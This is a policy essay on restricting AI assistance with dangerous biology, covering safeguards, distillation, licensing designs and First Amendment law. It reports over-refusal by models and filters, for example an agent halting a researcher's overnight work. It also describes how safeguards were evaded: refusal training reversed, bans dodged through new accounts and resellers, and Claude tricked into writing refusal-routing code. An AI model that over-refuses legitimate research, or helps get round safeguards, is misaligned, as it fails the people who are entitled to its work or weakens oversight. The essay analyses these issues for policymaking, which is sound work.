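Keeping the weights closed lets a developer tighten a safeguard, cut off a user or withdraw the model later, but users lose some benefits of an open model. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, an open model lets users keep their data private, adapt the model to a particular job and rely on a version that no provider can change or discontinue. Some safety research also requires access to the weights. Keeping the weights closed takes little computing, but the developer has to guard them against theft for as long as the model is dangerous.

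### Refusals and classifiers

A developer trains refusals by collecting pairs of good and bad replies to the same request and adjusting the weights to favour the good ones. When Meng and Zhang did this with a small Meta model, the success rate of requests designed to get dangerous replies fell from 59.7 to 3.0 per cent in one test. The training is cheap and does not slow the model down. But anyone with the weights can easily reverse it, and developers of open models often do little of it. Even the best open model in SecureBio's tests refused less than half of the dangerous prompts.

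The provider of a closed model can add a classifier that checks each question and answer and blocks the dangerous ones. General-purpose classifiers are poor at this. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) reports that ShieldGemma-9B caught only 50.9 per cent of biosecurity prompts, while Llama-Guard-3-8B caught 84.5 per cent but also flagged 11.3 per cent of harmless ones.

Because dangerous questions are rare, a classifier with even a modest false-alarm rate can block far more harmless questions than dangerous ones. If one in every 10,000 biology questions is dangerous, a million questions would include 100 dangerous ones. A classifier as accurate as Llama-Guard would catch about 85 of them and block about 113,000 harmless questions.

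Stricter filters block more harmless prompts. Meng and Zhang tested their three keyword lists as part of a live filter on 30 dangerous and 30 harmless prompts. The middle list caught 18 dangerous prompts and blocked 2 harmless ones. The longest list caught only 4 more dangerous prompts but blocked 11 more harmless ones.

Purpose-built classifiers can do much better. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system, which raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model. Most of those conversations presumably had nothing to do with biology, so a virologist would see more false alarms than that average suggests. The successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), saves computing by running a lightweight check on every exchange and sending only suspicious ones to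 a more demanding second stage. It was the most robust and the most efficient of the four systems compared.

Classifiers also work better when they see more of a conversation. Of 90 staged conversations described in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, a specialised biosecurity classifier had flagged 51.1 per cent after the first message and 97.8 per cent by the third. This supports requiring providers to screen whole conversations, although a classifier with three chances to flag a conversation will naturally flag more of them, including harmless ones.

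People have repeatedly bypassed both refusals and classifiers, so a rule that demanded perfect blocking would be impossible to obey. A more realistic rule would require providers to test their safeguards regularly and fix them quickly. Classifiers suit this rule because a provider can update one without retraining the model. Anthropic made such an update before the US government lifted export controls on two Claude models.

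### Watching accounts

A provider that monitors accounts looks for patterns that no single question would reveal, such as many accounts behaving as if one organisation ran them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) explains that the company combines classifiers with data about how customers use their accounts. Anthropic can demand proof of identity when it sees signs of abuse, and it bans accounts that don't provide it. The cases it disclosed range from espionage and fraud to biological misuse.

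Monitoring detects some misuse that refusals miss, but it reduces privacy and usually works only after the user has received at least a few answers. A ban lasts until the user opens another account, so it deters a hobbyist more than a government or a large company. Stricter identity checks would make bans last longer, though honest users would have to go through them too.

### When a comparable model is free

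All the controls on a closed model lose much of their value once an attacker can download an equally capable open one. To measure how long that takes, researchers take an open model's test score and look up when a closed model first reached it. The table gives recent estimates from AISI, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

| Source | Date | Ability | Lag behind the best closed models |
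|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days |

*How far behind are open models?* found that open models lag by four to six months on tests whose questions are public and by eight to ten months on tests whose questions are private. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer figure may be more accurate. None of these estimates is specific to biological or chemical weapons, and AISI warns against applying its results to other abilities.

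The gap in cyberattack skills between open and closed models has stayed roughly constant since July, though both have improved. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot with weights released in November, matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three simulated networks. The earlier Kimi K3 had trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in a joint British and American test, and The Decoder reports that its safeguards did not block any of the offensive work. Open models can also be cheaper to run. One long attack simulation cost AISI about $85 with either of two Claude models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

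No country can solve this alone. Raschka's figure of 93 days is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, while the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A US law that kept Ergo closed would not have changed which model was the best an attacker could download. It might still have mattered for a particular ability if Ergo was better at it than Kimi.

Supporters of restrictions reply that a delay of several months is worth having. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which network defenders can use the strongest closed models before attackers get similar models without safeguards. The argument is good for cybersecurity, where a defender can find and repair a flaw in days, but the repair still has to reach users. Epoch AI reported in October that an open model, GLM 5.3, had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000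 each.

Biological defences, such as new vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment, generally take longer to prepare than a software update. A four-month delay does little good if nobody starts work until the restricted model appears, but it helps more if governments treat each new closed model as a warning of what will soon be freely available. A law that restricts closed models should therefore also specify who must use the delay and for what.

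Developers of open models can still filter the training data, test how well the model resists being retrained on what was filtered out, and withhold the weights if it fails. Filtering is their most durable safeguard, so a legislature that wants to permit open models should probably put most of its effort into it.

### Copying a model through its answers

A company can also reproduce much of a closed model's ability without obtaining the weights. In distillation, a developer asks a strong "teacher" model many questions and trains a "student" model to imitate the replies. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's September report concerns companies that did it covertly with Claude.

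The largest case involved Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that makes the Qwen models. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, peaking at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to another. Anthropic also attributes over 23 million exchanges in the same months to Moonshot, and over 12.1 million in two weeks of July to DeepSeek. Moonshot and DeepSeek publish the weights of their models, so what they copy from a closed model can end up in one that anyone can download.

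The copied exchanges were mostly about programming, reasoning and long tasks. But Anthropic says its own research found that a model distilled from such exchanges can help with dangerous work in biology or cybersecurity even when they contain little about those subjects, because it picks up Claude's general reasoning without its safeguards. Anthropic describes this research only briefly and competes with the firms it accuses, so regulators should ask to see the evidence. If the finding holds, blocking every dangerous answer would not be enough, since a competitor could build a dangerous model largely from harmless answers.

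Controlled-substance law has no rule against anything like distillation. The nearest useful measure is the DEA's cap on production. A law could require providers to verify any customer who buys answers in bulk and to report coordinated groups of accounts to an authority and other providers.

Such a duty would have to cover all the leading providers. Anthropic reports that the Chinese company Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because of the safeguards. Zhipu's staff then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, which they judged less well protected.

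## The cost to legitimate users, and licensing as a remedy

Any safeguard that blocks dangerous answers also blocks some people who have good reasons to ask. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They propose multiplying two ratios to decide whether a restriction is worth its cost:

value ratio = (misuses ÷ legitimate uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

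targetedness ratio = (true-positive rate ÷ false-positive rate) × (effect on misuses ÷ effect on uses)

The value ratio compares the total harm from misuse with the total benefit from legitimate use. The targetedness ratio compares the share of misuses that the restriction catches (the true-positive rate) with the share of legitimate uses that it catches by mistake (the false-positive rate). The last term allows for restrictions that make an activity harder without stopping it. If the product of the two ratios is above 1, the harm the restriction prevents is greater than the value it destroys. The accompanying prose at one point inverts the targetedness ratio, which would give the worst-aimed restriction the highest score, so drafters should follow the formula instead.

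### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 legitimate requests about biology, each worth $10 to the person who sends it, and 10 requests from people planning harm. A filter catches 95 per cent of the misuses and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the legitimate requests, and a blocked user gets nothing. The filter then destroys $100,000 of value (10,000 requests at $10 each) and stops 9.5 misuses on average. It breaks even when

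expected harm per misuse = $100,000 ÷ 9.5 ≈ $10,500

A one-in-a-million chance of a disaster costing $10.5 billion has an expected harm of $10,500, so anyone who thinks a typical misuse is riskier than that should favour the filter.

Suppose the provider licenses researchers and exempts them from the filter, which cuts wrongful blocks to 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests. The lost value falls to $10,000 and the break-even point to about $1,050. A filter that caught every misuse but blocked 1 per cent of legitimate requests would lower the break-even point only to $10,000, so reducing wrongful blocks helps far more than catching more misuse.

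Licensing adds the cost of checking users. If the million requests came from 10,000 people and checking each person cost $2, the total cost would rise to $30,000 and the break-even point to about $3,200, which is still less than a third of the break-even point for the filter alone.

The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs are as hard to estimate as those for a risk threshold. Anderljung and Hazell therefore add conditions that don't need numbers. They think restrictions on what AI can do are justified when the potential harm is large, later measures such as policing are not enough, and a well-targeted restriction is available. They expect such restrictions to be blunter than later measures, because a developer knows less than the police do about what a user went on to do.

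One of Anderljung and Hazell's examples is a drug-discovery program that normally avoids toxic molecules. Two researchers reversed that setting, and within hours the program, running on an old laptop, had listed more than 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be deadlier than known nerve agents. Anderljung and Hazell suggest keeping such programs on the developer's computers, filtering out the most toxic results, and approving access for scientists who need those results to develop countermeasures.

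### How often models refuse legitimate biology

The false-positive rate is the easiest part of the formula to measure. Most models made few false refusals in SecureBio's BioTIER tests, but those tests used single questions. Scientists increasingly use AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps and use other software. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that each concealed a hazard.

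One routine task was to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as someone developing an antivenom might. One hazardous task was to help produce an unnamed protein that only the attached data file revealed to be a toxin. The researchers ran every task three times on 16 combinations of a model and the software that operates it. Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 per cent on the routine tasks and from 1 to 62 per cent on the hazardous ones, and nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than tasks with concealed hazards.

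Most of the safeguards did worse on these tasks than a filter that blocked requests at random, which would have equal true-positive and false-positive rates. They would do much better on ordinary traffic. The team wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid alarming words, while the routine ones were full of terms such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion".

These results look worse than those of the single-question tests for two reasons. First, a refusal at any step can end the whole task. If each step independently had a 2 per cent chance of refusal, a 20-step task would fail about a third of the time. Second, the routine tasks were closer to restricted subjects than many of SecureBio's harmless questions were, and Wintermute and colleagues say even an ideal agent might refuse some of them. The choice of tasks probably matters more than the number of steps, because most refusals came from the provider's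 filter before the model had begun to reason. The filter on GPT-5.5 blocked 40 per cent of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4 per cent.

The benchmark's makers also have an interest in looser filters. LatchBio sells software to biologists, and it built the benchmark with another biotechnology company, American Wetware. LatchBio quotes American Wetware's Patrick Boyle, who co-wrote the paper, as saying of using leading AI models for bioengineering that "my daily experience is one of frustration". For security reasons, the companies have published only two of the 107 tasks, so outsiders can't judge whether the routine ones are as harmless as described. The results are also becoming outdated, as LatchBio later reported that xAI's Grok 4.6 had the best overall score of any model it had tested.

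Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) used a more controlled method in *RefusalBench*. They wrote three versions of each of 47 protein-design tasks, differing mainly in the target: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a pathogen such as the tuberculosis bacterium, or one from a tightly regulated organism or toxin. In May 2026, the overall refusal rates of 19 models given identical prompts ranged from less than 1 per cent to about 95 per cent.

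They also measured how well each model distinguished between the versions, by subtracting its refusal rate on the human proteins from its rate on the most dangerous targets. Grok 4.20 did best, although it ranked only seventh in overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 did far worse than earlier Opus models, and was no better at catching the dangerous targets. A regulator who rewarded high refusal rates would therefore reward some safeguards that are poor at telling dangerous requests from legitimate ones.

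This score has a weakness too, because a high score partly reflects a readiness to refuse useful work. Many of the tasks with dangerous targets were defensive, such as designing a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin. Weidener and colleagues also work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence.

Scientists' complaints give a better idea of how refusals affect their work. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a discussion on OpenAI's user forum, one researcher describes leaving the company's coding agent to work overnight before a deadline and finding that it had stopped with a biosecurity warning. A virologist in Taiwan could not get an answer about whether the acidity inside cells changes during a viral infection. Someone else could not get a finished manuscript proofread. People with complaints are more likely to post than satisfied users, and nobody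 has checked these accounts, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

A provider can reduce the effect on legitimate users by passing a request to a weaker model instead of refusing it, so that the user still gets an answer. Anthropic does this with some biology questions to Claude Fable 5. According to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, the company cut these hand-offs in biology by roughly 85 per cent when it rewrote and retrained its filter. Just afterwards, in August, Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that a safety margin still blocks some low-risk questions.

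### Designs for a licence

A better filter can reduce false refusals only so far, because the same question can come from a vaccine researcher or an attacker. A licence gives the provider information about the user that the question does not contain. Three proposals differ mainly in who checks the user and when.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sets out NTI's scheme, which covers specialised biology tools but not general chatbots. The checks depend on how dangerous the tool is and whether the user downloads it or uses it as a hosted service.

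| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use it as a hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether two proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of proteins or genomes, not yet tested in a laboratory | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Redesigns a virus used in gene therapy so that it evades immunity | The same, with a reason to use it | Identified, legitimate users |
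| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens and checked against new laboratory data | The same, with a specific project that needs it | The same, with a reason to use it |

To be "identified", a user needs a working email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution or group. To show a reason, a user needs to pass a stronger identity check, such as a video call or government document, and give evidence of belonging to the scientific community, such as publications. For a specific project, the provider looks at grant papers or contacts a colleague who knows the user's plans.

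The hosted service gets lighter checks because the provider keeps control of it. This is a sensible trade, and it suits chatbots too. Hosting also helps scientists who lack the computers or expertise to run a model themselves. But Carter and Butchello leave the details of monitoring to each provider and admit that many of the methods are underdeveloped.

*Know your scientist* proposes that universities, hospitals and companies do most of the checking. It borrows from the rules against money laundering, which require banks to verify their customers and watch for suspicious transactions. A researcher would apply through an institution, which would confirm the person's identity and purpose and answer for any misuse. The AI provider would decide which institutions to trust, screen the model's output and watch for behaviour that doesn't match the stated project. If a vaccine researcher generated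 something resembling an influenza protein, a reviewer would let the work continue. If someone who claimed to be studying mitochondria did the same, the reviewer would investigate more closely.

Providers would also share a list of people and institutions that had lost access, so that a banned user could not move to a competitor. The list would make bans much more effective, but also much more damaging to anyone banned by mistake. The proposal requires a person to review any suspension, but lets each provider set the deadlines and the appeals process. A law that adopted the shared list should set both.

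*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes that providers check users only when they ask something in a grey area, so most questions would need no check. If the model's answer falls into a restricted category, the system withholds it and tells the user which check would unlock it. For moderately sensitive subjects, such as gene-editing protocols, an identity check costing less than $2 would be enough. For more sensitive ones, such as the surface features of a virus that antibodies recognise, the user would need a biosafety certificate.

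Wybitul argues that a provider can start by offering checks only for questions it would otherwise refuse. Legitimate users then lose nothing, since anyone who declines a check is simply refused as before. Extending the checks to questions that models now answer would make it harder for an attacker to split a dangerous question into ordinary-looking parts, but it would also inconvenience honest users. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that required a check for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 per cent of all queries. However, the burden would fall almost entirely on biologists, and a working virologist could need a check for nearly every question. Wybitul has not built or tested the system, which relies on the kind of classifier that performed poorly on LatchBio's tasks.

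### What developers offer now

OpenAI has the most detailed public rules. Its programme for ordinary models, set out in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, is open to organisations whose research purpose fits their institutional mission. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to act for the organisation. The terms cover misconduct policies, controls against misuse by insiders and a named person to oversee access. The organisation must report suspected misuse within 24 hours and pay any third-party claims arising from use that breaches the terms.

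OpenAI has separate rules for GPT-Rosalind, its family of models for the life sciences. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, approved organisations get one of two levels of access. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature and analysing data, and OpenAI monitors it more strictly. Research is for more advanced biology, includes the newest model and requires further review. At both levels, only authorised staff may use the model, and only for internal work. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that OpenAI also covers the cost for selected developers working on defences against pandemics.

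Anthropic's equivalent is smaller. IntuitionLabs, citing the company's own documents, describes an invitation-only programme for vetted life scientists.

Like registered drug handlers, organisations approved under these programmes take on duties in exchange for access. But the DEA must follow a statute when it grants or refuses a registration, while OpenAI's terms let it suspend access, without a refund, whenever it judges this necessary for safety or for its business. A rejected applicant can reapply, though OpenAI warns that this does not guarantee approval. This is ordinary commercial practice for an optional product, but leaving the decision to the seller would be much harder to defend if the law required a licence to get certain answers.

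### Five cases that test the designs

The five biology cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse are the best public evidence about the people a licensing scheme would have to judge. All of them involved working scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models.

| Work | What users hid | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application for making chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Location, behind a platform used by dozens of researchers | The filter blocked the requests, and the platform later sent similar ones to other companies' models |
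| Plans to adapt bird flu to mammals | Location and identity | The filters confined the work to two of Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help |
| Grant application on how poxviruses disable immunity | Location and identity, behind a reseller with more than a dozen customers | Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour |
| A catalogue of venom proteins and software to optimise them, mainly for new medicines | Location | The filter let most of it through |
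| Redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Location, and in progress reports the names of the toxin and viral proteins | The filter let most of it through |

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. Chikungunya research of this kind could help produce a vaccine, but according to the application, the work would take place at a military research institute. The poxvirus project involved deleting a gene to weaken the virus, and the same work would show someone else which gene to keep. If the five projects were legitimate, the bans count as a cost in Anderljung and Hazell's formula, and if they were weapons research, as a benefit. Outside experts cannot tell which they were, because Anthropic has withheld the countries, institutions and exact techniques, partly to protect the scientists.

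Identity checks would have exposed the disguises. A randomly generated email address would not meet NTI's requirement for a link to an institution, and a reseller could not honestly sign OpenAI's terms, which forbid sharing access with outsiders. But credential checks would probably not have screened out the scientists. Some had the laboratories, state funding and detailed research plans that NTI's highest level requires. The provider would still have had to decide whether to trust a foreign state's research programme. That decision requires intelligence about the institution and depends little on the applicant's qualifications.

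Vouching by institutions also fails if the institution itself can't be trusted. *Know your scientist* concedes that governments can set up front organisations and that an insider with a real post can misuse access slowly and carefully. Even an honest applicant may not know what the work is for. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

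Wybitul's system would have missed at least the two toxin projects, because it requires a check only after the classifier flags a sensitive subject. Anthropic designed its filter to keep novices from making known weapons, not to stop experts from redesigning venoms. It let the poxvirus application through because the project aimed to weaken the virus. A licensing scheme that relies on grey-area questions therefore needs a good schedule as well as good identity checks.

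Monitoring after approval depends on records. Part of the chikungunya group's traffic went through a service that promises not to keep users' conversations, a feature that businesses buy to protect confidential work. Relays also make monitoring harder, because the mixed activity of a dozen customers behind one account can't be compared with a single declared project. Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced biology requires retaining some data, along with signals about the account and institution. Scientists would then have to let an AI company keep a record of their unpublished research, linked to their names. A statute could limit how long the company keeps these records and who may read them.

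Bans had little lasting effect on the chikungunya platform, whose operator returned within days. Its developers also wrote software that sent more permissive models the requests Claude would refuse. They got Claude to write much of the code by describing it as a way to reduce excessive refusals. Requiring a licence for one company's model is much less effective when other companies' models require none.

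The cases also matter for the worked example, in which licensing saved $90,000 by reducing wrongful blocks. Suppose that enough misusers obtained licences to cut the share of misuses caught from 95 to 50 per cent. Another 4.5 misuses would get through, and licensing would be worse than the plain filter if the expected harm per misuse exceeded $20,000. Loose checks are therefore adequate for information that could do modest harm, but for information that could contribute to a catastrophe, refusing everyone is better than issuing licences that misusers can obtain.

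Anthropic chose these cases because they were unusual, so they don't show how common such projects are. In a 30-day search of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Excluding whole countries therefore blocks a good deal of harmless work and encourages scientists to use the resellers that make misuse hard to trace.

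### Researchers outside major institutions

Carter and Butchello warn that measures of legitimacy tend to favour well-resourced, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. A scientist at a small laboratory may have no institutional email address, few publications and no biosafety officer to sign a form. The biosafety certificates in Wybitul's scheme don't exist in every country.

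The developers' current rules add to the problem. OpenAI offers its academic plan for GPT-Rosalind only to laboratories at US universities, and approval for one laboratory does not cover the rest of the university. Other researchers need their organisation to have a business agreement with the company. In the forum discussion, the Taiwanese virologist says that their university has no institutional account and no budget for one, so researchers pay for personal accounts, which don't qualify. A doctoral student in immunology in the United States has the same difficulty, even after giving OpenAI proof of identity. Access also comes with duties, such as guarding against insiders and paying legal claims, that a drug company can accept more easily than a laboratory of four people can.

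Refusing these researchers harms security as well as science. Someone who can't get an answer from a monitored service may switch to one with weaker safeguards, and the virologist says OpenAI's policy is forcing this switch. A scientist studying an outbreak in a poor country may be among those whose access would do the most good.

Several proposals would widen access while keeping the checks. *Know your scientist* would let an institution sponsor independent researchers and take responsibility for them. This would help people with good connections, but a sponsor that could lose its own access has good reason to turn strangers away. Wybitul suggests that providers work with regional authorities and review applications by hand where the usual certificates are unavailable. Some of the experts Carter and Butchello consulted wanted people rather than software to judge unusual applications, and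 wanted access to be free or cheap for everyone who qualifies. The doctoral student proposes vetting individuals every year using a background check, academic records and published papers.

A route for individuals is the most important of these for anyone drafting a law. American drug law and the European rules on explosives precursors both have one. A similar route could work for AI if more dangerous information required stronger evidence, and if applicants could show competence in more than one way. A biologist with a government ID and a letter from a supervisor might get help with common viruses, while the most dangerous subjects would require an approved project at an institution open to inspection. The statute should set a deadline for decisions and allow an appeal to someone other than the company, because a researcher in the middle of an outbreak can't wait months for a reply.

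## Legal limits on restricting information

In the United States, a law requiring a license to get certain answers from an AI system would face a First Amendment challenge that a chemical ban does not. The amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and when someone invokes it against a limit on text, the government has to justify the limit. A company that challenges a limit on peroxide has to show that the legislature had no rational basis for it, and such suits almost always fail.

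Vermont can decide which drugs a pharmacy sells and to whom. But in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that barred pharmacies from selling records of a doctor's prescriptions for drug marketing without the doctor's consent. A lower court considering a similar New Hampshire law had called such records a commodity with no more protection than beef jerky. The Supreme Court started from the rule that information is speech and saw no need to make an exception.

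Content-based restrictions, which apply to speech because of its subject or message, are among the restrictions courts distrust most. A rule against explaining how to grow a virus is content-based because an official has to read the text to know whether the rule applies, whereas a limit on loudspeaker noise is not. Under a test known as strict scrutiny, courts usually uphold a content-based rule only if it serves a compelling interest and no less restrictive rule would do so.

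A prior restraint stops speech in advance, through a court order or a licence requirement, instead of punishing the speaker afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. A law that required a licence for AI answers on certain subjects could count as both a content-based restriction and a prior restraint.

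### Nuclear secrets

The strictest American law on technical information is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954. It restricts all data that officials have not declassified on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out without seeing a government file.

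In March 1979 a federal judge, Robert Warren, ordered *The Progressive* not to print Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb faster. That help would be modest, but the worst outcome he could imagine was nuclear annihilation, so he preferred to risk a mistake in the government's favour. Supporters of restrictions on AI reason in much the same way about answers that have a very small chance of contributing to a catastrophe.

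The order lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter with similar details, the government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article. No appeals court decided whether the order or the born-secret rule was constitutional. The rule is still in force, and its wording seems broad enough to cover a weapon design that a chatbot worked out from public sources.

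Biology has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act, so in the bird flu dispute the government's advisers could only ask the journals to leave details out. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) says the government is "somewhat unlikely" to use the Act to license AI unless Congress passes new legislation.

### Encryption software

For much of the 1990s, US export rules treated strong encryption software as a munition, and exporting it required a licence. The rules depended on form as well as content. The State Department let the engineer Philip Karn export a textbook that printed several encryption programs, but not a floppy disk of the same programs.

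Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. As Mark and Scher recount, he argued that the licence rule kept him from teaching it, presenting it at conferences or discussing it online. In 1996 a district court held that the rule was a prior restraint. An appeals panel also sided with him in 1999, by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express ideas to one another. It also objected that the rules gave officials unlimited discretion and denied applicants adequate review by a court.

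The full appeals court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. Bernstein got most of what he wanted, but his case set no binding precedent.

The panel's reasoning depended on people reading the code. Mark and Scher take the decision to mean that object code, the version a computer runs, is not speech, though the panel expressly gave no opinion on that. On this reasoning, model weights have a weaker claim to being speech than source code does, because nobody can read billions of numbers as an explanation of anything.

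### Instructions for bombs and drugs

In 1999 Congress considered two nearly identical bans on instructions, one for weapons and one for drugs. The weapons ban became law that August as 18 U.S.C. 842(p). It covers teaching people to make or use an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction, and distributing information about doing so. Either is a crime only if the speaker intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence or knows that the recipient intends to use it for one. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

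The intent requirement was deliberate. In 1997 the Justice Department had advised Congress that a ban would be hard to defend if it covered people who published such information with no criminal purpose. A chemistry textbook therefore stays legal even if it contains the same facts as a terrorist manual. But Jarrett Smith, a US soldier who sent bomb-making instructions to people online, was sentenced to 30 months in prison in 2020.

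Civil courts have also relied on intent. In 1997 an appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual that a contract killer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for that stage of the case, that it intended to help murderers, a concession few publishers would make again.

The drugs ban, section 205 of the *Methamphetamine Anti-Proliferation Act of 1999*, is the closest Congress has come to extending drug control to information. The Senate passed the act that year. The section required the same intent or knowledge as the weapons ban and carried up to ten years in prison, but it covered information that would serve any federal crime, violent or not, and it applied to every controlled substance. Because growing a plant counts as manufacture under drug law, the section could have applied to someone who told a medical marijuana patient in California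 how to grow it. A bill introduced in the House went further and included information about a drug's "manufacture or use".

Another section of the Senate bill dealt with online advertisements for drugs and drug equipment. If a web host ignored a federal notice to remove one, the bill would have treated the host as knowingly allowing the offence.

The American Civil Liberties Union objected to both sections. Its *Sign-on Letter to the House on the "Methamphetamine Anti-Proliferation Act of 1999"* argued that prosecutors trying to prove intent would probably intrude on activity that the First Amendment protects. In July 2000 the House Judiciary Committee voted 15–12 for an amendment by Democrat Tammy Baldwin and Republican Bob Barr to strike the information clause.

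The committee's report on the bill, *Methamphetamine and Club Drug Anti-Proliferation Act of 2000* (2000), criticizes "countless Internet web sites" with detailed recipes but gives no reason for the vote. NORML's *Committee Removes Constitutionally Questionable Provisions of ‘Anti-Meth’ Bill* (2000) attributes the vote to objections from civil liberties, drug reform, privacy and health groups. NORML campaigns for legal marijuana, so it had a stake in the result.

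The other methamphetamine provisions became law that October as part of the *Children's Health Act of 2000*, which has no information clause. The act did tighten federal controls on certain cold medicines used to make methamphetamine, lowering the threshold for retail sales from 24 grams to 9.

No court ruled on the clause. The weapons ban, which has almost the same wording, is still in force, so the clause's defeat is better evidence about the politics of such bans than about whether they are constitutional. The clause's breadth probably contributed to its defeat. A ban tied to the whole list of controlled substances covers marijuana growers as well as methamphetamine cooks, and a ban tied to a long list of biological topics would have the same weakness.

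### Intent, recipient and content

The Supreme Court has upheld one restriction on teaching that applied even if the teacher did not intend a crime. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), it let Congress forbid training and expert advice for foreign groups on an official list of terrorist organisations, even lessons in resolving disputes peacefully. The government had to prove only that the teacher knew the group was listed or engaged in terrorism. The Court stressed that people remained free to speak about the same subjects as long as they did not coordinate with a listed group.

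| Restriction | What it depended on | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Born-secret rule | Content | In force, but no appeals court has ruled on it |
| Encryption licences | Content and form | The government lost twice in *Bernstein*, then relaxed the rules |
| Weapons instructions, 842(p) | Content, plus intent or knowledge | In force, with convictions |
| Drug-making instructions | Content, plus intent or knowledge | A House committee removed it |
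| Training for terrorist groups | Recipient, plus knowledge | The Supreme Court upheld it |

The rules with the strongest legal support depend on the speaker's purpose or on who receives the help. No final appellate ruling supports either of the two rules that restricted information based on its content, regardless of the speaker's intent. The nuclear rule has lasted partly because the government dropped the main case that tested it.

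An intent requirement doesn't help much with chatbots, though. A company that answers millions of strangers does not intend any of their crimes. If a user announced a plan, the company might know about it, but prosecutors would have to show that a person there knew, and often only software will have processed the message. The case would be stronger if a classifier had flagged the account and an employee had read the conversation and done nothing. A law like 842(p) could punish someone who built a bomb-making chatbot for extremists, but it would not require an ordinary provider to refuse dangerous requests. A law that did require refusals would restrict content, and its constitutionality would depend on whether a chatbot's answer counts as speech.

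### Whose speech is a chatbot's answer?

In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that nobody with constitutional rights is communicating when a chatbot produces text. The developer built it to say almost anything, including things the developer never thought of or would reject. The user asked because they wanted something new. Salib compares the developer to a parent, whose child's remarks are not the parent's own, and the user to one of two people in a conversation. The AI has no constitutional rights, and a company's speech rights derive from those of its people.

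He is answering several scholars who disagree about who the speaker is. Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo attribute the output to the programmers. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson attribute it in many common cases to the AI's creators, and Cass Sunstein to the users. Toni Massaro and Helen Norton think existing law does not rule out rights for a sufficiently complex AI. Lawrence Lessig expects ordinary doctrine to protect the output and considers this a reason to rethink the doctrine.

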